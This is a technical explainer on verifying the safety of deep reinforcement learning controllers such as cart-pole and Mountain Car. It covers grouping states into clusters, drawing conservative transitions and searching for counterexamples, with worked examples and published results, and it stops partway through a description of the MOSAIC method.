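# Verifying the safety of deep reinforcement learning controllers with state clusters and counterexample search

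## Learned controllers and what a safety proof must show

State-cluster verification methods check whether a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning can ever bring the system it steers into a dangerous state. The controller, or policy, is a neural network that takes the system's current state and outputs an action. A training algorithm has adjusted the network's weights by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The state of a physical system consists of real numbers such as positions and speeds, so there are infinitely many states and checking them one at a time is impossible. The methods therefore group the states into finitely many clusters, work out which clusters can follow which, and search the resulting graph for a path from a start to a failure.

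Several methods use state clusters and counterexample search to verify controllers. Some divide the states with a fixed grid, while others derive the clusters from data. Some link two clusters whenever the real system could move between them, while others link them only when a simulated run has done so. A "safe" verdict can be a proof only if the links include every move the real system can make. Simulated runs may miss some of these moves, so a verdict based on them is only evidence of safety.

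### The closed-loop system

Cart-pole is the usual small example. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Four numbers make up the state s: the cart's position x and velocity v, the pole's angle θ from the vertical, and its angular velocity ω. At each time step the controller π receives s and outputs a push π(s). The laws of motion, written as a function f and known as the dynamics, give the next state:

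s′ = f(s, π(s))

A controller and the physical system it controls together form a closed-loop system. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, use a car's cruise control as an example. A closed-loop version measures the car's speed and corrects for hills and wind, whereas an open-loop version holds the accelerator in one position regardless of conditions. In a closed loop, each action affects the state on which the next action depends.

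Two sets of states complete the model. The initial set S₀ contains every state where a run may begin, and the unsafe set U contains every state that counts as a failure. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, started cart-pole with each of its four variables between −0.05 and 0.05, which is about 3 degrees to either side for the angle, and counted a lean of more than 12 degrees as unsafe. They dropped the usual limits on the cart's position, so a controller that keeps the pole upright is safe by their definition even if the cart rolls away forever. The engineer who defines U has to decide whether that is acceptable.

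If f and π are deterministic, each start state has exactly one run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Real systems also have gusts and sensor errors. The general model of Bacci and colleagues therefore adds a bounded unknown disturbance to the state and another to the measurement. One start state then has many possible runs, and all of them must be safe. In their car-following task, they proved 20 of 22 controllers safe with perfect measurements, but only 5 when each measurement could be off by up to 0.05. Each attempt was limited to 300 seconds, so some of the other 17 may be safe controllers whose proofs did not finish in time.

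### Safety over a bounded and an unlimited time

Safety means that nothing bad ever happens. Over a bounded number of steps T the property is:

for every s₀ in S₀ and every t from 0 to T, sₜ is not in U.

The condition covers every t ≥ 0 when time is unlimited. A counterexample is a run of the closed-loop system that begins in S₀ and reaches U. It is always finite, even when the property concerns unlimited time, because the failure happens at a particular step.

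The bounded property is much easier to check, and researchers often check only that. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wrote the cart-pole requirement for unlimited time but checked only the first ten steps. They also replaced f with a linear approximation, which is good while the pole is nearly upright, and checked a decision tree trained to imitate the neural network instead of the network itself.

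A safety proof for unlimited time needs an invariant, because checking runs step by step would never finish. An invariant is a set of states that contains S₀, contains nothing from U, and contains f(s, π(s)) whenever it contains s. A run that starts inside such a set stays inside it, by induction on the number of steps. Bacci and colleagues look for an invariant by computing sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, where X₀ is the initial set and each later set covers everything reachable in one step from the set before it. If some Xₖ lies entirely within the union of the earlier sets, every state in that union has its successor there too. The system is then safe forever, provided the union contains nothing from U. For the cart-pole controllers they could prove safe at a time step of 0.02 seconds, the computation reached such an Xₖ after 100 steps on average, or about two seconds of simulated time.

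### Liveness, and the property as written

Liveness requires that something good eventually happens. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) gives both safety and liveness properties for Aurora, a learned controller that sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. Lowering the rate when packet loss is very high is a safety property, and eventually raising it if conditions stay excellent is a liveness property.

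No finite run can refute a liveness property, because the good event might still happen later. In a finite model, a verifier can look for a loop that the system could repeat forever without reaching a good state. With continuous states, this search can miss violations, because a run can avoid the good states forever without exactly repeating a state. Eliyahu and colleagues note that even a running counter in the state prevents a repeat. One solution is to set a deadline, such as "the rate rises within 50 steps". A finite run can break this requirement, so it is a safety property, which a search for a path to failure can address.

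A verifier checks only the formula it receives, so a valid proof does not rule out a mistake in how the formula expresses the intended property. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes an error in the published Aurora results of whiRL, the tool that Eliyahu and colleagues built. The property had been encoded incorrectly, and whiRL's authors confirmed the mistake.

### Why testing is not enough

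Testing can expose flaws in a controller but cannot establish their absence, as Eliyahu and colleagues put it. If an engineer simulates cart-pole from a million start states and the pole stays up every time, infinitely many start states remain untested, and each simulation covers only a finite number of steps. They add that a learned controller often runs in conditions unlike those of its training, so a good record in the training simulator is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

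Average scores leave out even more. Bacci and colleagues capped their cart-pole training episodes at 8,000 steps and stopped training when the mean reward over the last 50 episodes reached 7,950, or after 20 million steps. With one point for each step survived, a controller could reach that mean by completing 49 episodes and letting the pole fall at step 5,500 in the other.

Closely spaced tests do not cover the gaps between them when a controller can only push left or right. They would if nearby states always led to nearby runs, with a known bound on how fast the runs drift apart. But such a controller has boundaries in the state space where its output flips, so two states on either side of a boundary receive opposite pushes, however close they are. Saying anything about the states between two tests requires reasoning about a whole region at once, which is the purpose of a cluster.

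### Why single decisions are not enough

Much of the research on verifying neural networks checks whether a single call of the network gives an acceptable output for every input in some region. The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its networks compress a large rule table that engineers computed without deep reinforcement learning, but they still run in a closed loop. One property from that literature requires the network to command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

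Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such properties do not establish that the aircraft will miss each other. That also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on what the network advises when it runs again a second later. They analysed the whole loop, assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and still found collisions. These favourable assumptions strengthen the finding, since a system that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to be safe in worse ones, but they would have made a proof of safety much less valuable.

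A robustness check tests whether small input errors leave a controller's decision nearly unchanged. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) observe in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller can pass this check at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as small deviations add up. Conversely, a decision that looks bad need not make the system fail. When a controller is balancing a pole, for example, later pushes can correct one push in the wrong direction.

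### The cost of checking many decisions at once

The direct remedy is to give a solver t copies of the network, connect each copy's output to the next copy's input through the dynamics, and have it check whether any start state leads to a failure within t steps. Following Eliyahu and colleagues, Landers and Doryab report that this raises the worst-case complexity for a network with n nodes from 2^n for one call to 2^(t·n) for t calls.

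The base 2 comes from the ReLU, the usual building block of these networks, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once a solver has fixed which of the two cases applies at every node, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. A network with n such nodes has up to 2^n combinations of cases, and t copies have t·n nodes and so up to 2^(t·n) combinations. The cart-pole networks of Bacci and colleagues had two hidden layers of 64 nodes, or 128 nodes in all, so one call allows up to 2^128 combinations, about 3 × 10^38, and ten calls allow up to 2^1280, about 10^385. The formula gives only an upper bound, and solvers do far better in practice because they can discard most combinations without examining them. The bound still shows why long runs are hard for methods that treat a run as one large network.

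Such a check also cannot rule out violations in longer runs. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes this as the main weakness of the first version of whiRL, which could find violations only within a chosen number of steps.

With clusters, a verifier only has to compute where one step can lead from each cluster. It therefore analyzes one call of the network at a time, and the computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps t. The verifier must still check every cluster, though, and there can be enormously many when the state has many variables.

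### The method in outline

Computing where one step can lead from a whole cluster usually requires an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the real system can reach and possibly some that it cannot. The simplest kind represents each quantity as an interval. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x + 2 lies between 2 and 3, which is exact. But interval arithmetic gives x − x the range from −1 to 1, although the true answer is 0, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. If an over-approximation avoids U, the real system does too, but if it overlaps U, the overlap may contain only states that the system cannot reach.

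A verification method is sound if its "safe" verdict is always true of the system as modelled, so a sound proof about the equations for a cart does not guarantee the safety of a cart with a worn wheel. A method is complete if it always reaches a definite verdict, safe or unsafe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "undecided" to everything is sound. Over-approximation typically keeps soundness but gives up completeness. Claims to have both need careful reading. For example, Bak and Tran prove that their procedure, if it keeps refining, eventually either proves safety or finds a real counterexample, but the safety proof applies to a modified system that rounds the state before the network receives it, while the counterexample applies to the original system.

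A verifier groups the continuous states into clusters and draws an edge from one cluster to another wherever a single step of the closed loop might lead from the first to the second. For instance, Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build a finite model whose abstract states soundly over-approximate the environment. The verifier then searches the cluster graph for a failure path, which leads from a cluster containing initial states to one containing unsafe states. If it finds one, it checks whether some run of the real closed-loop system follows the path into U. If no run does, the path is spurious and exists only because the clusters are too coarse, so the verifier splits some of them, a step called refinement, and searches again.

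If the search finds no failure path and the edges include every move the modelled system can make, the controller is safe in that model for all time, because the clusters reachable from the start form an invariant. If the check turns a failure path into an actual run, that run is a counterexample, which an engineer can replay in simulation and use to retrain or override the controller. Otherwise, time or memory runs out with failure paths still unresolved, and the controller may be safe or unsafe.

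Undecided cases are common even on small problems. The procedure of Bacci and colleagues, which uses polyhedra instead of a cluster graph and has no refinement loop, can also stop without an answer. In 2021, with 300 seconds for each attempt, it proved four of six cart-pole controllers safe at a time step of 0.001 seconds and three of the six at 0.02 seconds. It neither proved the others safe nor found a case in which the pole falls.

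## Grouping continuous states into clusters

A verifier must group states into clusters before it can draw edges between them. The cluster boundaries may come from a grid, recorded states, or the actions and values that the trained networks compute, but many of the resulting clusters do not meet the requirements for a proof.

### What a proof requires of the clusters

Every state that the closed-loop system can reach must belong to a cluster. If a run could leave the clusters, the graph would not cover what happens afterwards, so the absence of a failure path would not prove that the run is safe. The verifier does not know the reachable states in advance, but it can divide a bounded region into clusters and add one outer cluster for everything beyond it. If it labels the outer cluster unsafe, any path into that cluster counts as a failure path, which may raise false alarms but cannot cause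 the verifier to miss a failure.

The version of cart-pole that Bacci and colleagues used does not limit the cart's position, so a safe run can carry the cart outside any bounded region. The cart's position does not directly affect the pole's motion, but it may affect the controller's pushes, so a verifier cannot ignore it. The verifier needs either clusters that are unbounded in position or a stricter definition of safety that also limits the cart's position.

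A cluster labelled safe must also contain no unsafe state. If the pole fails at a lean of more than 12 degrees, a cluster that covers 10 to 14 degrees contains both kinds. The verifier can count the whole cluster as unsafe, which may create spurious paths, or cut it at 12 degrees. Similarly, a cluster that contains even one initial state has to count as initial. Writing R for the set of reachable states and C₁ to Cₖ for the clusters, the conditions are:

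R ⊆ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ, and Cᵢ ∩ U = ∅ for every Cᵢ labelled safe.

Clusters may overlap. When they do, the verifier draws an edge to every cluster that might contain the next state. This adds edges, but the verdict remains sound.

Finally, the solver must be able to process the description of each cluster. Many solvers for ReLU networks accept linear inequalities together with the two cases of each ReLU node. A box in two variables, such as θ between 0 and 2 degrees and ω between −1 and 1, takes four linear inequalities. A polyhedron is also suitable, because linear inequalities define it. A ball is harder, because Euclidean distance involves squares.

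### Equal boxes and hand-written boundaries

A grid requires no data from the controller. The engineer supplies a lower bound lᵢ, an upper bound uᵢ and a box width gᵢ for each variable sᵢ, and the position of a state's box along that variable is:

kᵢ = ⌊(sᵢ − lᵢ) / gᵢ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With angles from −12 to 12 degrees and boxes 2 degrees wide, a lean of 3.5 degrees gives (3.5 + 12) / 2 = 7.75, so the state falls in box 7, which runs from 2 to 4 degrees. The outermost edges lie on the failure limit, so no box contains both safe and unsafe angles. Twelve intervals for each of the four cart-pole variables give 12⁴ = 20,736 boxes, and this count grows exponentially with the number of variables.

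A grid easily meets all the conditions for a proof, provided there is an outer cluster. Its weakness is that its boxes are all the same size. Boxes may need to be small near a boundary where the controller switches from pushing left to pushing right, but much larger ones would be enough where the controller always does the same thing.

An engineer can also write the boundaries by hand as true-or-false statements, called predicates, such as "the pole leans left" and "the cart is moving right". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that puts states in the same cluster when they satisfy the same predicates. With m predicates, there are at most 2ᵐ clusters, and they cover every state. If each predicate is a linear inequality, the clusters are polyhedra. If one of the predicates is "the state is unsafe", no cluster mixes safe and unsafe states. Choosing predicates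 that also reflect where the system goes next is difficult.

### k-means and its cells

The k-means algorithm fits clusters to data. Its input is a set of recorded states and a number of clusters k, and it tries to choose the clusters Cⱼ and their centres μⱼ so as to minimize the total squared distance from each state to its centre:

Σⱼ Σ_{s in Cⱼ} ‖s − μⱼ‖²

K-means starts with k random centres and assigns each recorded state to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its assigned states, and repeats both steps until no assignment changes. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the states and their centres, so the procedure eventually stops, but it may not find the clusters with the smallest total. Different random starts can therefore give different clusters.

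The output also determines regions, because any new state can go to its nearest centre. A state s belongs to the cell of μᵢ if ‖s − μᵢ‖² ≤ ‖s − μⱼ‖² for every other centre μⱼ. Both sides contain the term ‖s‖², which cancels, and the remaining condition is linear in s:

2(μⱼ − μᵢ) · s ≤ ‖μⱼ‖² − ‖μᵢ‖²

Each Voronoi cell is thus a polyhedron with at most k − 1 faces. The cells cover the whole state space, so k-means can produce clusters that a solver can process. This derivation assumes straight-line distance. With Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each variable, the cells can have bends and notches, and a solver may have to split them into pieces.

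The k-means objective does not include the controller, the dynamics or the unsafe set. A cell can easily extend across the 12-degree limit, and the verifier then has to split it there into two polyhedra. The clusters also depend on the units of measurement. Recording the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution to every squared distance by 10,000, so the pole would have almost no effect on the clusters. Rescaling the variables to similar ranges avoids this problem, but no rescaling guarantees that nearby states behave alike.

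### Why nearby states can behave differently

In the standard cart-pole simulator, a push of 10 newtons changes the velocity of a cart at rest by about 0.2 metres per second in one step of 0.02 seconds. Two almost identical states on either side of the boundary where the controller switches direction receive opposite pushes, so their cart velocities can differ by about 0.4 metres per second one step later. A cluster that contains both states needs edges to two quite different parts of the state space.

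States can also look close because the comparison leaves out a variable. In Mountain Car, another common test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. A fast car may be able to climb out from a point where a slow car still needs to build up speed. *Hierarchical Representation Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) reports an experiment that grouped Mountain Car states into 20 clusters, using 200 recorded runs of 200 steps each. The learned clusters separated slow states near the centre from fast states there.

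Even with sensible clusters, the system's next cluster can depend on how it entered the current one. Suppose an object moves 0.5 metres per step along a line divided into one-metre clusters, so it spends exactly two steps in each. Its next step keeps it in the same cluster from half of the positions and takes it to the next cluster from the other half, so a model that records only the cluster might give it a probability of 1/2 of leaving at each step. In this model, an object that has just entered a cluster has a probability of 1/4 of still being there two steps later, when the real object would always have left.

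The original system has the Markov property, which means that the current state contains all the information needed to predict the next one. Simplified representations of the state are not guaranteed to keep this property, as Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a related result, that a learning algorithm can behave differently when it interacts with a model built from clusters than when it interacts with the real process and receives only the cluster of each state.

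The loss matters most for methods that calculate probabilities. A graph with conservative transitions can have one edge for staying in the cluster and another for leaving. These edges cover every real run of the moving object, but they also allow runs in which the object stays for ten steps, which may create spurious paths.

### Tree-based clusters and CAPS

Hierarchical clustering produces coarse and fine clusters at the same time. One version starts with each recorded state in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at a chosen height gives a set of clusters. These clusters contain only recorded states, so a verifier needs a further rule to decide where any other state belongs.

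Decision trees provide that rule. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) used a tree in *CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) to turn a controller's behaviour into a graph that people without technical training can read. An earlier method, from Topin and Veloso's *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also summarized controllers as graphs of clusters, but McCalmon and colleagues note that its clusters have no descriptions in words and its graphs can become very large.

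CAPS begins with fewer than 500 recorded time steps. For each step it stores the state, the action, the next state, and the state's value, which is the total future reward the trained network predicts. An algorithm called CLTree scatters artificial points uniformly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two kinds apart. Each branch tests one quantity against a threshold, such as whether the speed is below 0.03. The tree keeps splitting until it isolates regions where recorded points are dense, and these regions become the clusters. Removing the lowest branches merges small clusters into larger ones.

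McCalmon and colleagues include the action and the value when clustering states because similar states do not always lead to similar behaviour. This makes the clusters more uniform but harder to use in a proof. Each region of a tree that tests only state variables is a box, but if a branch tests whether the value is above 50, the solver has to analyze the neural network that outputs the value to determine which states belong to the cluster.

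To choose the height l of the tree, CAPS minimizes the sum of three terms:

value score + average action entropy + α · (number of clusters)

The value score squares the difference between the average value in each cluster and a prediction based on the clusters that follow it. The formula as published leaves out the reward for the step itself, so even perfect clusters would have a nonzero score in Mountain Car, which gives a reward of −1 at every step. The entropy is zero if the controller takes the same action throughout a cluster and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The last term penalizes large graphs, and α sets the strength of the penalty. CAPS then labels each cluster with predicates written by the user. Since it does this after forming the clusters, a badly chosen predicate makes the description worse but doesn't change the graph.

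McCalmon and colleagues tested the graphs on people recruited online, who saw a Mountain Car scene and had to identify the matching cluster and the controller's next action. Across all 46 answers, the success rate was 70%, compared with 16% for the next best kind of graph. The 80% rate they report covers only the 20 people who took longest to answer. These results measure how well people understand the graph, which may still leave out a rare and dangerous move.

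*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version that uses the same clustering and also estimates how likely the controller is to fail from each cluster. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) gives a CAPS graph to a model checker, but does not treat the absence of a violation as proof of safety.

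### Grouping by action or value

Grouping states by the controller's action would prevent any cluster from mixing left and right pushes. For a ReLU network, the set of states in which the controller pushes left is a union of polyhedra, but there may be far too many of them to list. A practical alternative is to start with boxes, use a solver to check whether the action is constant in each one, and split those where it is not. A cluster with a constant action can still be imprecise, since it could contain both states where the pole is nearly upright and states where it is about to fall.

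Many controllers compute a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action now and then continuing as usual. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses Q-values to group states for testing. Its strict form merges two states only if their Q-values are equal for every action. A looser form divides the range of Q-values into intervals of width d and merges states if their Q-values for each action fall in the same interval, so a larger d gives fewer clusters. With d = 1 and boundaries at whole numbers, 6.2 and 6.9 fall in the same interval, but 6.9 and 7.1 do not.

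Fixed intervals define separate clusters, whereas a rule that merges any two states whose values differ by less than 1 does not. Under that rule, 6.2 matches 6.9 and 6.9 matches 7.6, but 6.2 does not match 7.6.

States can be grouped by their Q-values because a controller that computes the same values for two states treats them as equivalent. Grouping states this way is useful for choosing varied tests, but it is weak support for a proof. Two cars on different roads may have the same expected reward while heading towards different hazards. Q-values are also learned estimates, and they may be least accurate in unusual states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a standard learning algorithm does not come close to the best behaviour when it uses clusters of states with nearly equal action values.

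### The value-semantics method

In *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nie, Du and Zhao (2024) grouped states by their rewards and likely successors as well as their physical variables. They tested the method on three simulated driving tasks: staying in a lane, following another car, and crossing an intersection. For each task, they ran a trained controller 1,000 times, built the model from 80% of the data, and kept the rest to check it.

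The method first divides the range of each action into equal intervals. It then reduces the state to a few quantities, such as relative speed, angle and distance, with the help of algorithms that infer from data which variables influence which. It cuts each quantity into intervals and adjusts their lengths until each interval contains enough recorded states and the differences within it are small. Finally, a variant of k-means merges the resulting cells, using this distance in place of the straight-line one:

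d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [c_R |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_P d_P(P(·|s₁, a), P(·|s₂, a))] + c_D D[A(s₁), A(s₂)] + c_T D[s₁, s₂]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(·|s, a) gives the probabilities of the possible next states, and d_P measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The maximum runs over the actions available in both states. The last two terms penalize differences in the sets of available actions and in the states themselves, and the constants c are weights. Two states are therefore close only if every shared action earns a similar reward in both and leads to similar next states.

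In the car-following task, the intervals reduced 11,858 recorded states to 2,931 cells, and clustering reduced these to 1,930 clusters under one of four rules for choosing k. With the new distance, the model's mean absolute error was 43.4, compared with 191.7 for straight-line distance with 2,000 clusters and 85.0 for a metric from earlier research with 1,930. The new distance had the lowest error in all three tasks under all four rules.

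Nie and colleagues then used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to compare the models with the real system:

| Probability of a crash | Real system | New distance | Earlier metric | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, within 60 steps | 20.80% | 19.35% | 17.33% | 18.73% |
| Car following, within 51 steps | 0.00% | 0.19% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The paper describes the new distance as consistently more accurate, but its crash estimate for car following was the worst of the three. The reward in that task is 0.05 times the car's speed and does not include the gap to the car ahead, so states with very different gaps can earn the same reward. This may have contributed to the error, although the experiment did not test it. At the intersection, all three models underestimated the risk of a crash, which is more dangerous in a safety check than overestimating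 it.

Nie and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities by counting observed moves. They leave for future work a proof that their model matches the real system, and mention bisimulation as one way to get it. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels, such as "crashed", and every move from one is matched by an equally likely move from the other to a bisimilar state. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) uses bisimulation to prove that probabilistic properties carry over between a small model and a full game in which three robots collect flags while avoiding cameras. The full game's states, about 820 million of them, are discrete. In a continuous system, slightly different states usually have slightly different successors, so exact matches are rare. A safety proof can rely on a weaker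 requirement, that every real move has an edge in the graph.

### States that no run has visited

Clusters fitted to data start out as groups of recorded points. If a cart-pole controller keeps the pole within 3 degrees of vertical in every recorded run, the data contain no states in which the pole leans 8 degrees. The sample may also be very small. CAPS allows 500 steps, which at 0.02 seconds per step is ten seconds of cart-pole data.

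A verifier can extend the clusters to unvisited states, and the clustering method determines how. The outermost k-means cells already extend to infinity, so a cell whose recorded states all lie near 3 degrees may also include leans of 8, 12 and 40 degrees. A decision tree also divides the whole space, but CLTree treats regions with few real points as empty, so the verifier has to keep those regions as separate clusters. The verifier can also draw a box around each group of points and assign everything between the boxes to the unsafe outer cluster.

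Extending the boundaries assigns unvisited states to clusters but does not show how the system behaves in those states. The verifier still has to check the entire cell against the unsafe set and compute the possible next states from everywhere in the cell.

### DeepSafe

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method that clustered data and then verified whole regions. The method searches for regions in which a network should give the same answer for every input, then tries to prove that the network does. Its version of k-means starts with as many clusters as there are possible answers. If a cluster contains inputs with different correct answers, the algorithm runs k-means again within that cluster, until every cluster has a single answer.

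Each cluster then becomes a ball around its centre. The radius r is the average distance from the recorded inputs to the centre instead of the largest, since inputs near the edge are more likely to have a different correct answer. For a cluster with answer l and each other answer l′, the solver Reluplex searches for an input x that satisfies:

‖x − centre‖ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l)

If no such x exists for any l′, the network gives answer l throughout the region.

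Reluplex accepts only linear and piecewise-linear constraints, so it can handle Manhattan distance but not straight-line distance. For their test on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters with straight-line distance and verified them with Manhattan distance at the same radius. The Manhattan-distance region lies entirely inside the straight-line ball, so any input it contains belongs to the cluster, although the paper prints the inequality between the two distances the wrong way round. However, in the five dimensions of the ACAS Xu inputs, the region that Reluplex checked has only about 5% of the ball's volume.

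Clustering 2,662,704 inputs with known answers produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with only one. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest clusters for up to 12 hours each. Reluplex proved 18 of them safe against every wrong answer. It proved 9 others safe against some wrong answers before time ran out, and reached no result for 3. In 6 clusters it found inputs for which the network gave a different answer. A narrower search based on the developers' advice confirmed such inputs in 4 of those 6. The developers accepted these as real errors but considered them unimportant borderline cases. These outcomes account for only 36 of the 40 clusters.

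DeepSafe's regions cannot be used directly as the nodes of a cluster graph. The method ignores sparse clusters and leaves gaps between the balls, so an aircraft could move from a verified region into unverified states. Even within the 18 regions, the proof covers only single decisions, not the closed loop.

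## Computing the transitions between clusters

To prove anything about whole runs instead of single decisions, a verifier needs edges showing which clusters can follow which. The proof requires an edge for every possible transition, so when the exact transitions are hard to compute, the verifier overestimates which clusters can follow each one.

### The conservative edge rule

Let F(s) = f(s, π(s)) be the state that follows s after one step of the closed loop. The verifier draws an edge from cluster C to cluster D if some state in C can move into D in one step:

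C → D whenever F(s) ∈ D for some s ∈ C

A graph has conservative transitions if it has an edge from cluster C to cluster D whenever F maps some state in C to a state in D. It may also have other edges. To prove safety, suppose that the clusters cover every reachable state, that every cluster containing an initial state counts as initial, and that no cluster reachable from an initial one contains an unsafe state. The first state of any real run s₀, s₁, s₂, … lies in an initial cluster. If sₜ lies in a reachable cluster C, then sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ) lies in some cluster D, and the graph has an edge from C to D, so D is also reachable. By induction, every state of the run lies in a reachable cluster, so none is unsafe.

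The argument holds for runs of any length. It also holds with disturbances. F(s) is then a set of possible next states, and the verifier draws an edge to each cluster that the set intersects.

In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) express the requirement as F(C) ⊆ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₘ, where D₁ to Dₘ are the clusters that C has edges to. They list missing transitions among the typical errors of inexperienced model-builders.

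The converse of the theorem is false, because a path through the graph may match no real run even if every edge matches a real move. For example, every move from cluster C to cluster D may land in one corner of D, while only states in another corner move on to an unsafe cluster.

### Bounding a single step

The verifier usually has to over-approximate F(C). Suppose C is a box. The verifier first bounds the actions that the network can output on C. Each node of the network adds up its inputs with weights and a constant:

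z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

To find the largest possible z, the verifier uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. To find the smallest possible z, it uses the opposite bounds. A ReLU node then turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval for the network's output.

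The verifier then puts C and the interval of actions into the equations of motion. Interval arithmetic produces a box B that contains every possible next state, provided the computer rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

Finally, the verifier connects C to every cluster that B touches. On a grid, it can find these clusters by applying the rounding formula for box positions to both ends of B along each variable. If B touches mᵢ grid intervals along variable i, C gets m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ edges. With four variables, C gets 16 edges if B touches two intervals along each variable, and 81 if it touches three. If B extends beyond the grid, C also gets an edge to the outer cluster. For clusters that are polyhedra, such as k-means cells, a solver can check whether the linear inequalities that define the cluster and B have a common solution.

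### A worked example

Consider a cart on a track with position x in metres and velocity v in metres per second. The time step is half a second, and the controller's output u is an acceleration:

x′ = x + 0.5v, v′ = v + 0.5u, u = −ReLU(x + v − 0.4)

The clusters are grid boxes one unit wide in each variable. Let C be the box with x between 1 and 2 and v between 0 and 1. The input to the ReLU lies between 0.6 and 2.6, so u lies between −2.6 and −0.6. Interval arithmetic then gives:

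x′ from 1 to 2.5, and v′ from 0 − 1.3 = −1.3 to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

This result touches two grid intervals in position (1 to 2 and 2 to 3) and three in velocity (−2 to −1, −1 to 0, and 0 to 1), so C gets six edges.

Some of these edges don't correspond to any real transition. Interval arithmetic treats v and u as independent, so its lower bound of −1.3 combines a cart at rest with the hardest braking, even though the controller brakes hardest when the cart is moving fast. Since the input to the ReLU is always positive on C, u equals 0.4 − x − v, and substituting this gives v′ = 0.5v − 0.5x + 0.2. The true range of v′ is −0.8 to 0.2, and the smallest box around the real next states touches only four clusters.

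One of those four edges is still spurious, because the real next states form a parallelogram that does not fill its box. To reach the cluster with x′ between 2 and 3 and v′ between 0 and 1, a state would need both v ≥ 4 − 2x and v ≥ x − 0.4, which is impossible for v below 1.07. Only three of the six original edges therefore match real moves. If moving left faster than 1 metre per second counted as unsafe, plain interval arithmetic would produce a one-step failure path from C that no state in C can follow.

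### Tighter shapes and curved dynamics

A verifier can replace boxes with polyhedra that follow the slanted edges of the real set. Peper and colleagues compared the two on Mountain Car, using a controller they had trained by deep reinforcement learning. They divided the states into a 100 × 100 grid of boxes and checked from which of these clusters the car always reaches the top. Building the graph took 0.18 seconds with boxes and 2.5 seconds with polyhedra. Polyhedra reduced the average number of successors only from 4.64 to 4.37, but they reduced the largest number from 80 to 51. With boxes, the model checker verified 83.6% of the clusters from which the car really succeeds, and with polyhedra it verified 89.1%. Peper and colleagues estimated the number of clusters that really succeed from a denser grid.

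Polyhedra helped much less in the other nonlinear test, where a vehicle with a hand-designed controller steers around an obstacle. With 216,000 clusters, they increased the build time from 9 to 162 seconds but increased the share of good clusters verified only from 21.7% to 22.0%.

When the dynamics are linear, the verifier can find the smallest box by computing where the corners of C go. When they are nonlinear, this method can miss real transitions. For example, if s′ = s² and s lies between −1 and 2, the endpoints go to 1 and 4, but s = 0 goes to 0, which is outside the interval between them. Peper and colleagues describe two remedies from existing tools. One moves the centre of the cluster and adds a margin based on how fast nearby states can move apart. The other moves the corners using a linear approximation and adds a bound on the approximation error.

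These remedies require differentiable dynamics. If the controller chooses between fixed pushes, the closed-loop dynamics are discontinuous at every switching boundary, so the verifier first has to separate the regions with different pushes or account for every push that might occur in C.

### Finding where the action changes

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents MOSAIC, a method that divides each cluster by action. For an action a, it adds a final layer to the network whose output is negative if the network chooses a and positive if it does not. It then bounds this output over a box. If the upper bound is below zero, the network chooses a everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is above zero, the network never chooses a there. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half along its longest side and repeats the test on both halves.

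For each ReLU that might be either on or off, MOSAIC uses linear bounds. If the input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output y satisfies:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

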